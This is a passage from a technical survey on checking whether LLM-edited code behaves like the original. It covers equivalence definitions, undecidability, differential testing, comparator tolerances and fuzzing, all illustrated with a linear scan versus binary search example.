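# Checking whether LLM-edited code behaves like the original: shared test inputs compared with SMT solving, model checking and theorem proving

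## What functional equivalence means and how it can be checked

Programmers use large language models (LLMs) to refactor working code (change its structure but keep its behaviour), speed it up, translate it into another language, or fix one fault and leave the rest alone. The person reviewing the edit rarely has a precise description of what the code should do, but does have a reference program, which is either the code before the edit or another version they trust. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they show the same observable behaviour on every valid input, meaning every input the program has to handle properly. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,400 program pairs for testing whether LLMs can judge equivalence, starts by defining it as identical outputs for all possible inputs, then adjusts the definition to each kind of code, for instance by ignoring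 rounding errors in programs for graphics chips.

Programmers were checking edited code against the original long before LLMs. In regression testing, they run the old and new versions on a fixed set of test cases and compare the outputs. Regression verification, its formal counterpart, tries to prove that the versions agree. *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures* (Godlin and Strichman, 2008) lists refactoring, performance optimisation and backward compatibility among its uses. Even small edits can go wrong. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of post-release fixes in major operating systems were incorrect.

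### A faster search with a different answer

Suppose a program searches a sorted array for a value x. The original code scans from the left and returns the first index holding x, or −1 if x is absent. An LLM asked to make the code faster replaces the scan with a binary search, which checks the middle element and discards half of the remaining elements at each step.

```c
int scan(const int a[], int n, int x) {
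    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] == x) return i;
    return -1;
}

int search(const int a[], int n, int x) {
    int lo = 0, hi = n - 1;
    while (lo <= hi) {
        int mid = (lo + hi) / 2;      /* rounds down */
        if (a[mid] == x) return mid;
        if (a[mid] < x) lo = mid + 1;
        else            hi = mid - 1;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

This is a sensible edit, and both functions return the same result on sorted arrays of one or two elements. With one element, both check index 0. With two, mid starts at (0+1)/2, which rounds down to 0, so the search also begins at the left end. If a[0] equals x, both return 0. If a[0] is smaller than x, both go on to index 1. If a[0] is larger than x, the search immediately returns −1. The scan still checks a[1], but it also returns −1 because a[1] is at least as large as a[0] in a sorted array.

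The two functions can disagree once the array has three elements. On [5, 5, 9] with x = 5, the scan returns 0, but the search starts at mid = (0+2)/2 = 1, finds a 5 there and returns 1. This input is a counterexample, meaning a valid input on which two programs behave differently, and it is a smallest one because the functions agree on every shorter sorted array. Repeated values don't always cause a disagreement. On [5, 9, 9] with x = 9, both functions return 1. At length three, the functions disagree exactly when the first two elements both equal x.

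Whether anyone would notice the change depends on the code that calls the function. In a sorted array that contains x, the first index holding x equals the number of elements smaller than x, and a caller may well use it as that count. After the edit, such a caller would wrongly count one element smaller than 5 in [5, 5, 9].

### Full, partial and conditional equivalence

Defining equivalence as "the same behaviour on every valid input" doesn't settle how to treat inputs on which a program never halts, or edits that are meant to change behaviour. Researchers have responded with several definitions. Godlin and Strichman alone list six, including one for reactive programs such as operating systems, which read inputs and emit outputs for as long as they run. Three definitions cover most edits.

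Let f be the reference program, g the edited one and V the set of valid inputs. Following Charalambous and colleagues, let ⟦f⟧(x) be the set of outputs that f can produce on input x. If f is deterministic, this set contains one output when f halts on x and is empty when f runs forever.

Full equivalence is the strictest of the three:

⟦f⟧(x) = ⟦g⟧(x) for every x in V.

Functional equivalence requires the two programs to halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs on them, even where the original has bugs. This is the right requirement for a refactoring, a performance edit or a translation, where no change in behaviour was requested. The binary search edit is of this kind, but it does not meet the requirement.

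Partial equivalence leaves termination aside:

if ⟦f⟧(x) and ⟦g⟧(x) are both non-empty, then ⟦f⟧(x) = ⟦g⟧(x), for every x in V.

Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, call partial equivalence the most common definition. It suits the same edits as full equivalence, provided that the code obviously halts or someone establishes termination separately. Otherwise it can mislead badly. Suppose the LLM had written lo = mid where the code above has lo = mid + 1. The loop would then never end on [3, 5] with x = 5. Yet on arrays without repeated values, the broken search would still be partially equivalent to the scan, because every answer it gives is right. A program that never halts on any input is partially equivalent to every program. Godlin and Strichman therefore treat mutual termination (one program halts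 exactly when the other does) as a separate property, and define full equivalence as partial equivalence plus mutual termination.

"Partial equivalence" is not always defined the same way. In the formula given by Charalambous and colleagues, the two versions must agree on every input for which the original, f, halts. An edit that introduces a hang therefore fails, while one that fixes a hang passes, which is what one would want for a repair. However, their tool guarantees agreement only on inputs for which both versions halt. An evaluator who reads "partially equivalent" in a tool's output should find out which meaning applies.

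Conditional equivalence, also called regression equivalence, restricts the comparison to the inputs where behaviour should stay the same:

if φ(x), then ⟦f⟧(x) = ⟦g⟧(x), for every x in V.

Here φ is a condition that the evaluator supplies. Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo (2010) proposed the idea in *Conditional equivalence* because most bug fixes and new features change what a program does, so requiring both versions to agree on every input would reject the edit the programmer wanted. For a new feature behind a flag, φ(x) is "the flag is off". For a bug fix, φ(x) is "the old version behaved properly on x", and the new version may behave in any way on other inputs.

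We can also choose how much of the output to compare. Charalambous and colleagues give the example of a function that should subtract two units from both the width and the height of a box. The old code leaves the height unchanged, and the edit corrects this. Comparing the whole box shows a difference because of the fix. The caller reads only the width, and comparing just the widths shows no difference.

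The search example also has a natural condition. If x occurs at most once in the array, there is only one correct result, and the scan and the search agree at every length up to 2³⁰ elements. (Past that, lo + hi can exceed the largest 32-bit integer.) Alternatively, one can allow every sorted array and loosen the equality. *Automating Regression Verification* (Felsing, Grebing and colleagues, 2014) uses the term relational equivalence when the two results must satisfy a stated relation other than equality. Under the relation "both return −1, or both return an index holding x", the two functions also match on [5, 5, 9].

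### Equivalence is not correctness

That looser relation raises the question of what the function was for. Suppose the requirement had been "return some index holding x, or −1 if there is none". Both versions satisfy it on every sorted array within the size limit, even though they are not equivalent. A failed equivalence check therefore does not by itself show that the new code is faulty. Strichman and Godlin's *Regression Verification* has the user decide whether each counterexample is a bug or a legitimate change.

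An equivalence check can also pass faulty code and reject a repair. If the original scan had stopped one element early, with the loop condition i < n − 1, it would have returned −1 for [5] with x = 5. An LLM edit that restructured this loop faithfully would keep the fault and pass a check of full equivalence, while an edit that fixed the fault would fail. Sayedoff and Strichman accept that equivalence to an earlier version is a weaker notion than correctness because the earlier version may have had the same problems.

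The main reason to check equivalence rather than correctness is that checking correctness requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, written separately from the program. Strichman and Godlin observe that describing what a piece of code should do is often as hard as writing it, and that it is unrealistic to expect programmers of industrial software to go much beyond simple assertions. In an equivalence check, the old code replaces most of the specification. Felsing and colleagues add that when two versions are long but similar, the work of proving them equivalent depends mainly on how much they differ, not on how long they are. An LLM edit that changes twenty lines of a large module benefits from this, but a translation into another language does not, because it changes every line.

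### What undecidability rules out

No algorithm can take any two programs whatever and always report correctly, after finite time, whether they are equivalent. Computer scientists say that the problem is undecidable. Machiry, in *Undecidability of Program Properties*, proves it in a few lines from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program M ever stops on a given input w. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm answers that question for every M and w. Now take two tiny programs:

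```c
int main1(int a) { return 1; }
int main2(int a) { M(w); return 1; }
```

Consider two programs built from any program M and input w. The first always returns 1. The second runs M on w and then returns 1, so it is equivalent to the first if and only if M halts on w. A universal equivalence checker could therefore decide whether any program halts on a given input. No such checker can exist, because the halting problem is undecidable.

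This argument applies only to full equivalence. Under partial equivalence, the two programs count as equivalent whatever M does, because a run that never ends gives no output to compare. Changing the last line of `main2` to `return 2` makes the proof work for partial equivalence too, because the programs are then partially equivalent exactly when M does not halt. Conditional equivalence is no easier in general, since φ can be a condition that every input meets.

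It is tempting to conclude that proving equivalence is hopeless, and that does not follow. The theorem excludes a single procedure that succeeds on all pairs. It has no bearing on whether a proof exists for the pair on an evaluator's desk. Felsing and colleagues give a neat case, two functions that add up the integers from 1 to n:

- g₁(n) returns 0 if n ≤ 0, and otherwise g₁(n−1) + n.
- g₂(n, s) returns s if n ≤ 0, and otherwise g₂(n−1, n+s), so that s carries the running total.

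The claim is that g₁(n) = g₂(n, 0) for every n, an infinite set of inputs. The proof first establishes a slightly stronger statement, g₁(n) + s = g₂(n, s) for every s. For n ≤ 0, both sides equal s. For larger n, if the statement holds for n−1, then g₂(n, s) = g₂(n−1, n+s) = g₁(n−1) + n + s = g₁(n) + s. Setting s = 0 gives the claim. The solver Eldarica found the statement linking g₁ and g₂ automatically in about three seconds.

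Because equivalence is undecidable, a sound tool will sometimes report "unknown" or run out of time instead of proving or refuting it. The alternative is to check a narrower form of equivalence. Of the six notions that Godlin and Strichman define, only k-equivalence is decidable, and only if the variables range over finite sets of values. It compares executions in which no loop runs more than k times and no recursion goes deeper than k.

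### One mismatch against any number of matches

Equivalence is a claim about every valid input, so one counterexample refutes it. The result on [5, 5, 9] therefore shows that the binary search is not equivalent to the scan, however many other tests pass. A counterexample must satisfy the program's preconditions, which are the conditions an input must meet for the program's behaviour on it to matter. Here the array must be sorted, so the unsorted array [7, 5] with x = 5 is not a counterexample, even though the scan returns 1 and the search returns −1.

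Matching outputs on some inputs do not prove that two functions are equivalent. With 32-bit integers, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose a sorted array of length two and a value to look for. The two functions would match on all of them and still not be equivalent. As Edsger Dijkstra remarked, testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception that Dijkstra knew about, which is that testing every possible input is a proof if the set of inputs is finite. Running all the length-two cases would therefore prove the functions equivalent for arrays of that length. Testing every input takes little compute for a function of one 8-bit argument, but it becomes infeasible for arrays almost immediately. When some inputs remain untested, matches can support a claim about how rarely the programs disagree,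 but this requires a probability argument and a stated distribution of inputs.

### Four ways to check

Sayedoff and Strichman give a small template that turns any question of equivalence into a question about one program. Apart from notation it reads:

```c
i = any_valid_input();
assert(f(i) == g(i));
```

The two versions are at least partially equivalent if the assertion can never fail. The four methods differ in how they handle the first line.

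In differential testing, the evaluator runs both programs on the same concrete inputs and treats any difference in output as a finding. The result covers only the inputs tried, but the method works on nearly any code that runs, at any size. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, describe its use at Google on a codebase of billions of lines.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver treats the input as an unknown. A tool translates both programs into logical formulas over integers, arrays and similar data, and the solver searches for input values that make the outputs differ. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exist, it has proved the programs equivalent for every input the formulas describe. Loops are the hard part, because a formula of fixed size cannot spell out an unlimited number of iterations.

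Model checking systematically explores all of a program's executions. Bounded model checking, which is common for software, checks every execution within a maximum number of iterations that the user sets for each loop. The binary search passes a check limited to arrays of up to two elements, but a check that allows three elements can return the counterexample [5, 5, 9]. Many bounded model checkers pass their formulas to an SMT solver or a closely related solver, so this method overlaps with the previous one.

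In a theorem prover such as Lean or Rocq, a person or, more recently, an LLM writes a proof that a small trusted program checks step by step. The proof can use induction to cover arrays of any length, much as in the summation example. Somebody has to state exactly what to prove and find the argument. No proof of full equivalence exists for the scan and the binary search, but with unbounded integers one can prove that they agree on every sorted array in which x occurs at most once.

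## Settling what counts as the same behaviour

Before running the scan and the binary search side by side, an evaluator has to decide which inputs are valid, what to observe while the functions run, and when two observations are equal. These decisions make up the comparison rule and can change the verdict, but an evaluator can easily skip them by accepting the test tool's defaults. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, examined 127 assertions from LLM-written tests that trusted reference solutions had failed. In 34, the expected output differed from the reference's. Three of the 34 used invalid inputs and two differed by less than the benchmark's rounding tolerance, which left 29 mismatches.

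### Valid inputs

One shortcut is to call an input valid whenever the reference program runs on it without failing. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses this rule in a tool that has an LLM write the input generator. The rule is too permissive for the array search, because the scan returns normally on the unsorted array [7, 5]. That input would count as valid, and the comparison would end in a false alarm, a report of a difference that does not matter or cannot occur on valid inputs. Type checks don't help, because sorted and unsorted arrays have the same type, so someone has to add to the rule that the array must be sorted.

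The opposite mistake, a false acceptance, is harder to notice because the check passes two programs that are not equivalent. Dristi and Dwyer illustrate their tool with an LLM-written generator that produces sorted lists of distinct integers for testing a binary search function. The scan and the search agree on every such list, so the faster edit would pass however long the test ran. The comparison rule would then exclude lists with repeated values, even though nobody had decided that repeated values don't matter. Evaluators who use generated inputs should therefore treat the generator as part of the rule.

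The reference can also be wrong. Usami and colleagues stopped one planned batch of tests because a reference solution that finds roots of polynomials failed 7 of 788 added inputs. At one root it returned, the polynomial's value was about −143, while the permitted error was 0.0001. It makes sense to run the reference alone first and set aside the inputs on which it malfunctions. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which covers automatically written programs for graphics chips, has a rule that a failure of the reference never counts against the new code. Refactoring needs an exception to this rule when the old code is designed to reject a bad input with an error, because that error is part of its behaviour and the input belongs in the comparison.

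### What to observe

Besides returning a value, a function can raise an exception, change its arguments, write files, print, or never finish. DIFUZZI compares return values or printed output, and leaves file writes and changes to global state to future work. Suppose a Python function returns the median of a list. The original sorts a copy, and the LLM's version sorts the list itself. The return values always match, but the caller's list is now in a different order. To catch this, the evaluator has to compare the arguments after the call as well.

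Two programs can also raise the same exception after different side effects. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) lists this among the errors in LLM-written exception code, where the generated check throws at a different point from the developers' check. For example, a payment function that refuses an overdraft after debiting the account raises the same error as one that refuses it beforehand, but leaves the account debited.

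A workable guide is to observe whatever a caller could come to depend on. Observing everything would not work, because log timestamps, temporary file names and memory addresses differ between any two runs. Running time also differs, and a performance edit is meant to change it.

### ProbeGen's comparator

Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, describe their equality test in more detail than most. Their tool, ProbeGen, has an LLM read two Python functions and propose inputs that might make them behave differently. It then runs both functions on those inputs and compares the results with ordinary code. Each choice in the comparison code has a decent reason but can also hide a real difference between the functions.

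| ProbeGen's choice | Reason for it | A difference it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Two floating-point numbers are equal if Python's `math.isclose` accepts them (by default, a gap of up to one part in a billion) | Harmless reordering of arithmetic changes the last digits | 1,000,000,000,000 against 1,000,000,000,500 |
| NaN ("not a number") equals NaN | In standard arithmetic NaN does not equal itself, so a function returning it would differ from itself | One program returns NaN because data are missing, the other because of an overflow |
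| All exceptions are equal, whatever their type or message | Error wording varies between correct programs | The original rejects an input with a `ValueError`, and the edit crashes on a misspelt variable name |
| Only the first 1,000 elements of an iterable count | A Python iterable can be endless | The edit drops the last row of a 5,000-row result |
| Most other values go to Python's own `==` | Programmers already define equality this way | The original returns 1, and the edit returns `True` |

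Allamanis and Yin consider these choices reasonable for their experiment but expect other tasks to need different ones. For edits to working code, the treatment of exceptions probably needs to change first, because a caller that catches `ValueError` will not catch the crash. Comparing exception types and ignoring messages is a fair compromise unless some caller reads the messages.

The same comparator can also raise false alarms. With its default settings, `math.isclose` treats only zero as close to zero, so 0 and 10⁻²⁰ count as different. `==` treats two objects with identical contents as unequal if their class doesn't define equality.

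An absolute tolerance, a fixed gap for numbers of any size, avoids the problem near zero but can hide far more differences. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) studied KernelBench, a benchmark for LLM-written GPU kernels (small programs for graphics chips). Its check allows an absolute error of 0.01 plus 1% of the expected value. One task computes a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. With 393,216 entries, the average weight is about 0.0000025, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Du and colleagues also found that in a stricter variant of the benchmark, four extra kinds of input raised the share of faults detected by 4.0 percentage points, and a tighter tolerance raised it by 4.5.

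A tolerance that is too tight rejects correct code. In *MKEvolve* (2026), an absolute tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output of an attention block, a standard component of language models, while 0.01 missed two of five bugs. *MKEvolve* therefore runs correct code 20 times, sets a tolerance for each operation from the errors observed, and compares intermediate results as well as the final one. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) likewise sets a separate rule for each task. It allows an error of 10⁻⁶ in a physics simulation and up to 16 differing bytes in an image of the Mandelbrot set, and it ignores white space and letter case in text.

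Unlike equality, closeness also isn't transitive. If an LLM edits a program ten times and the evaluator compares each version only with the one before, the results can drift by up to ten times the tolerance without failing any comparison. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

### Order, randomness, time and leftover state

Some functions return several items in no particular order. Allamanis and Yin describe a task that asks for the indices of certain array elements, where one program returns [3, 4] and another [4, 3]. Sorting both lists before comparing them prevents a false mismatch. Converting them to sets would too, but would also make [3, 3, 4] equal to [3, 4]. Either way, the evaluator has to know that no caller depends on the original order.

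ProbeGen assumes that the programs use no randomness. If they do, the evaluator can start both from the same random seed, but this works only if they draw the same random numbers in the same order. An edit that draws them in batches may be correct and still give different results. The evaluator can then compare the distributions of results over many runs, which is a weaker check. The current time is easier to handle, because the evaluator can treat it as an input and give both programs the same fixed clock.

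An easy way to test the rule is to run the reference twice and compare the results. If they don't match, the rule depends on something that varies from run to run. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) found that 126 of 2,638 GPU kernels were measurably nondeterministic. Partly for this reason, its headline count of faulty kernels changed from 1,487 to 1,482 when the whole comparison was run again.

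Repeating a test filters out differences caused by chance, but it can also filter out faults. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, presents Testora, a tool that compares a project before and after a pull request (a proposed change to its code). Testora reruns each test that exposed a difference and discards the test if the difference disappears, so it could miss an edit that makes threads clash occasionally. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, run each test 20 times under both versions and keep it if it passes every time under one and fails at least once under the other. This keeps tests that expose an intermittent fault introduced by the edit, provided that the fault appears at least once in the 20 runs.

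The two programs must not affect each other either. If both receive the same Python list and the first one sorts it, the second gets a sorted list and may give the right answer only because of that. Each program needs its own copy of the input and preferably its own process. Pradel builds the two versions in separate containers. The comparator can also carry state from one input to the next. In the checker that Usami and colleagues use, the tolerance can change between inputs, so the verdict on a pair of outputs may depend on what came before it.

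### Time-outs and missing results

A time-out shows only that a program had not finished when the limit expired, and the program might be slow or might run forever. If the reference finishes and the edit does not, it is sensible to treat that as a difference, so *CompoundingKernel* never counts a time-out as a pass. The limit should depend on the reference's running time. Usami and colleagues allow four times that, with a minimum of four seconds. This is ample for catching the faulty search with lo = mid, which loops forever on an array that the scan finishes almost instantly.

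Tools differ in how they treat a test on which both programs fail. DIFUZZI counts it as agreement, and so does ProbeGen when both programs raise exceptions. Testora discards the test because it probably misuses the code. Counting shared failures as agreement is risky if the generator produces many bad inputs, since the programs can then "agree" hundreds of times without returning a result. This hardly affected the DIFUZZI experiments, where only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made the reference fail.

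Discarding whole comparisons can greatly change the published result. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), six LLMs produced 4,368 refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer removed 830 that led to time-outs or compilation errors and found that 933 of the remaining 3,538 (26.4%) were not equivalent to the original. Including the 830 would put the rate between 21.4% (933 of 4,368), if all of them preserved behaviour, and 40.4% (1,763 of 4,368), if none did. The higher end seems more realistic for compilation errors, because a refactoring that doesn't compile hasn't preserved the program's behaviour. Time-outs are less clear, since the original may be slow on the same input.

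Honest reporting includes the programs that ended without a verdict and gives the success rate both with and without them. Charalambous and colleagues do this for the part of their tool that infers descriptions of functions. With one model, that part succeeded on 36 programs, which is 85.7% of those that ended in a verdict and 70.6% of all 51.

### Differences that may not matter

Some differences will be hard to classify under any rule, however careful. ProbeGen found such a difference between two functions that count how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case and allowing overlaps. For the text ΣΣΣΣ and the string ΣΣ, the reference returned 3 and an LLM's version returned 1. The Greek capital sigma has two lower-case forms, σ within a word and ς at its end. The reference lower-cases each letter separately, so every sigma becomes σ and there are three overlapping matches. The LLM's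 version lower-cases whole strings, so the text becomes σσσς and the search string becomes σς, which occurs once.

Allamanis and Yin think this might be irrelevant in a student exercise but significant in software for several countries. The task description doesn't settle whether it is a bug, and two of the researchers found this case contentious when they judged such cases by hand.

ProbeGen passes every difference to an LLM filter, which receives the task description, the input and the two outputs, but not the code. The prompt instructs the LLM to mark the difference as irrelevant if the input violates a precondition, even an unstated one (a typical case is a negative number of students), or if the outputs differ in a way that doesn't matter for the task.

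The filter sometimes keeps differences that don't matter and sometimes discards ones that do. Its precision was 77.1% by human judgement, so nearly a quarter of the differences it kept were false alarms. That figure excludes wrongly discarded differences, which are the more dangerous error. The filter did badly on vague descriptions, some string tasks and preconditions that are hard to check, such as a graph having at most one cycle. The human judgements are also uncertain, as the two annotators' agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

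Such a filter is useful for deciding which differences to read first. It is a poor way to decide whether a refactoring is acceptable, because a refactoring must keep the old behaviour even where the description is vague. When the same irrelevant difference keeps appearing, the evaluator can exclude it by adding a precondition to the rule, such as "the text contains only ASCII characters", which a program can check without error. This is best done before the final run, because a precondition added after a failure may be correct but may also just be a way of getting the edit through.

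### Edits meant to change behaviour

When an edit should fix a bug, the old code is the wrong standard for at least some inputs. One remedy is to compare the edit with a fix that people already trust. Wang and colleagues compared LLM patches for real problems in open-source Python projects with the developers' own fixes. In one case, SymPy, a mathematics library, raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The developers corrected the check, while the LLM's patch disabled it whenever evaluation was off. Both patches fixed the reported problem, but if a point really has an imaginary coordinate and evaluation is off, the developers' version raises an error and the LLM's version accepts the point.

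A mismatch with a trusted fix is weaker evidence of an error than a mismatch in a refactoring. A bug report rarely determines every detail of the repair, so two programmers can fix the same bug in different ways. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

Without a trusted fix, the evaluator can require agreement only where behaviour should stay the same. This is the conditional equivalence of the previous section, and the main task is writing down the condition. In *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) have an LLM list the behaviour to preserve and the behaviour to change before it writes any tests. One example is a patch to the video downloader yt-dlp that was supposed to handle broken Vimeo links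 in posts on the site Patreon. Under behaviour to preserve, the LLM listed that posts with working links should download as before. The patch's link check always failed, so working links stopped downloading too, and a test based on the list exposed this.

LLMs are not yet dependable at telling intended changes in behaviour from unintended ones. The tool's best F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of regressions it finds, was 0.61 out of 1. Testora first finds differences in behaviour, then has an LLM use the text of the pull request to sort them into intended and unintended. Pradel reports 58% precision and 60% recall for the sorting. A programmer who knows the purpose of the edit should at least check the sorted list.

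Restricting the outputs compared can serve the same purpose as restricting the inputs. In the box-shrinking fix from Charalambous and colleagues, the caller reads only the width. For a box 10 wide and 6 high, the old code gives 8 by 6 and the corrected code gives 8 by 4. Comparing only the widths gives 8 both times, and would still expose an edit that made the width wrong.

The narrower comparison is reliable only if the list of callers is complete. A second caller that computed the area would get 48 before the edit and 32 after. The fix may have been meant to change this result, but an evaluator who compares only widths will miss the change. Some behaviour should stay in the comparison whatever the caller reads. For example, Charalambous and colleagues count a new memory leak or out-of-bounds access as a regression even if every returned value is unchanged.

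### A written rule for the array search

Something very like the running example happened in the Rust programming language. Version 1.52, released in May 2021, made the standard library's binary search faster in the best case and changed which match it returned when values repeat. Rust Magazine's *Optimize Binary Search of Rust* connects the change with an outage of the Polkadot blockchain network later that month. In the forum thread *Polkadot postmortem (kind of caused by Rust nightly change)*, one participant replied that the documentation had explicitly left the choice of match open since Rust 1.0. The new search therefore behaved the same as the old one if judged by the documentation, but not if judged by the index it returned.

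For the scan and the binary search, the rule could read as follows.

> A valid input consists of any integer x, an array of 0 to 2³⁰ integers in non-decreasing order, with repeats allowed, and n equal to the array's length. The comparison covers the return value, the contents of the array after the call, any crash, and whether the search finishes within four seconds or four times the scan's running time, whichever is longer. Inputs on which the scan crashes or runs for more than a minute get no verdict, but their number should be reported. On every other valid input, the two functions count as equal if neither changes the array, the search neither crashes nor times out, and the return values r1 and r2 pass the test below.

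The test of the return values comes in two versions:

```c
/* same-index version */
r1 == r2

/* any-match version */
(r1 == -1 && r2 == -1) ||
(0 <= r1 && r1 < n && a[r1] == x &&
 0 <= r2 && r2 < n && a[r2] == x)
```

The edit fails the same-index version on [5, 5, 9] with x = 5. It passes the any-match version on every valid input, because the search finds x whenever x is present and returns only positions that hold x. The any-match version needs the array and x as well as the two results, so a tool that compares only the outputs cannot apply it. It is the right choice only if every caller can use any match. The same-index version is needed if a caller treats the index as the number of smaller elements, or if the evaluator cannot find out what the callers do.

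## Choosing the test inputs

The comparison rule for the array search allows about 6 × 10³⁷ inputs for arrays of length three alone, far more than anyone can run. An evaluator might run a few thousand, and the choice of inputs can determine whether the binary search passes.

### Inputs without expected answers

Choosing inputs for a differential test is easier than writing a unit test, because the reference program supplies the right answers, which somebody would otherwise have to work out. Allamanis and Yin call this kind of differential test a probe and say this is why probes are easier for LLMs to write than unit tests. A probe cannot contain a wrong expected answer, although it can still use an invalid input.

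Probes can also detect differences that unit tests miss. In an example from Allamanis and Yin, the unit test asserts that a set has seven elements, while the probe returns the set itself. Two programs that produce different sets of seven elements would both pass the unit test, but the probe would return different results for them.

However, a mismatch does not show which program is right. *BACE* (2026), a system that generates code and tests together, therefore turns each mismatch between two candidate programs into two tests, each expecting a different program's output. This problem doesn't arise in refactoring, because the old code is the standard.

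### What random arrays miss

Suppose the evaluator draws ten 32-bit integers uniformly at random and sorts them. Ten values form 45 pairs, and the values in each pair are equal with probability 1/2³², so the array contains a repeat with probability of about 45/2³², or 10⁻⁸. The chance that at least one of 2,000 such arrays contains a repeat is about 1 in 48,000.

To expose the edit, an array must contain a repeated value, x must be that value, and the binary search must reach the second copy before the first. In a ten-element array, the search reaches the second copy first at three of the nine places where two neighbours can be equal. If x is a randomly chosen element of the array, about one in 700,000 runs of 2,000 inputs each would expose the edit. If x is a random 32-bit integer, it will almost never be in the array, so both functions will almost certainly return −1 for all 2,000 inputs.

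Much smaller inputs work far better. There are four sorted arrays of three elements when each element is 0 or 1: [0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1]. Taking x as 0 or 1 gives eight cases, and x is present in six. Three of those six expose the edit: [0, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 1] with x = 0, and [1, 1, 1] with x = 1. A computer can run all eight cases in less than a millisecond.

Small inputs cannot reveal bugs that appear only at larger sizes. If an edit switches to a different algorithm above 1,000 elements, no array of three elements will reveal a mistake in that algorithm. A sensible test set therefore includes many short arrays with a few distinct values and some long arrays with widely spread values.

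### The tests that come with the code

The easiest inputs to obtain are those in the existing test suite. The evaluator runs the suite on both versions and records whether each test passes and, where possible, what the functions return. The suite may contain few tests. Dristi and Dwyer count an average of 7.7 tests per problem in HumanEval, 3.0 in MBPP and 21.2 in APPS, three standard collections of programming tasks.

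Large projects have more tests, but evaluators don't always run them all. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, accepts an LLM's patch if it passes the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. When Wang and colleagues also ran all the other test files, some accepted patches failed. Running all the existing tests takes only computing time, so it is a good first step.

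Developers write tests for their own code. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that the tests submitted with a fix are meant to check that particular fix. Developers don't design them to distinguish every correct solution from every incorrect one.

A refactoring can also stop the old tests from compiling, for example by renaming a method they call. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having an LLM write a small extra class that uses the changed code only through public methods and compiles with both versions. The LLM then writes tests for this class, and the same tests run on the code before and after the edit.

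One of their examples shows that a test input may have to be a sequence of calls. The original Java method copies an array of tokens into a new list and returns it. The edited method returns `Arrays.asList(tokens)`, a fixed-size view of the array. Both lists have the same contents, so comparing them right after the call finds no difference. The difference appears when the caller adds an element, which works on the original method's list but throws an exception on the edited method's list.

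### Constrained fuzzing

Fuzzing means generating large numbers of test inputs automatically. Many fuzzers produce strings of bytes, and code called an input generator turns each string into arguments for the function. The generator has to produce valid arguments, or most of the run will be wasted.

Dristi and Dwyer checked the thousands of LLM refactorings described in the previous section with a procedure they call Eq@DFuzz. It has four steps:

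1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and an example input, and writes constraints on the arguments. If a function takes a sorted array and its size, for instance, the constraints must put the elements in order and set the second argument to the array's length.
2. A person checks the constraints for every task by hand.
3. Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python, generates inputs that satisfy the constraints. It generates 2,000 inputs for a single function and 1,000 for a complete program, which takes longer to run.
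4. The original and the refactored code run on every input. A single mismatch makes the pair non-equivalent, and the pair counts as equivalent if all outputs match.

The first three steps come from *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025), which aimed to score how similar two programs are. Dristi and Dwyer ran the fuzzer five times on each pair and averaged the share of matching outputs. Eq@DFuzz reuses the constraints from that work, so it doesn't repeat the hand checks, which are the laborious part. An evaluator with new code has to do those checks.

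DIFUZZI, the later tool by Dristi and Dwyer, replaces the person with three automatic checks. The generator must compile, it must turn 100 random byte strings into inputs without an error or a time-out, and the reference program must run normally on those inputs. If a check fails, the LLM gets the error messages and tries to repair the generator, up to three times. The generator of distinct integers from the previous section would pass all three checks, so somebody still has to read the generator and add the valid inputs it leaves out. For the array search, drawing the elements from 0 to 3 in half of the arrays would be enough.

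DIFUZZI also uses coverage, a record of which lines and branches of a program have run. When an input reaches a new part of either program, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further inputs by altering its bytes. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) argues for this kind of guidance because unguided tests may repeat the same paths and miss code that seldom runs. Coverage helps if an edit contains a special case for, say, negative numbers, but not with the array search, because neither function has a branch that runs only when a value repeats.

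Fuzzing with no constraints beyond argument types tends to produce false alarms. Allamanis and Yin tried this with Hypothesis, a Python library that generates random inputs, and allowed three minutes of processor time per program. Many of the differences it found came from inputs that the programs were not meant to handle. For example, nearly all the longer arrays it generated for the array search would be unsorted.

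### Inputs from an LLM that reads both versions

A fuzzer generates inputs without using information about what the code is for, but an LLM can read both versions, find where they differ and write an input to test that difference. If it finds that the scan returns the first match while the binary search can return a later one, [5, 5, 5] with x = 5 is enough to test this.

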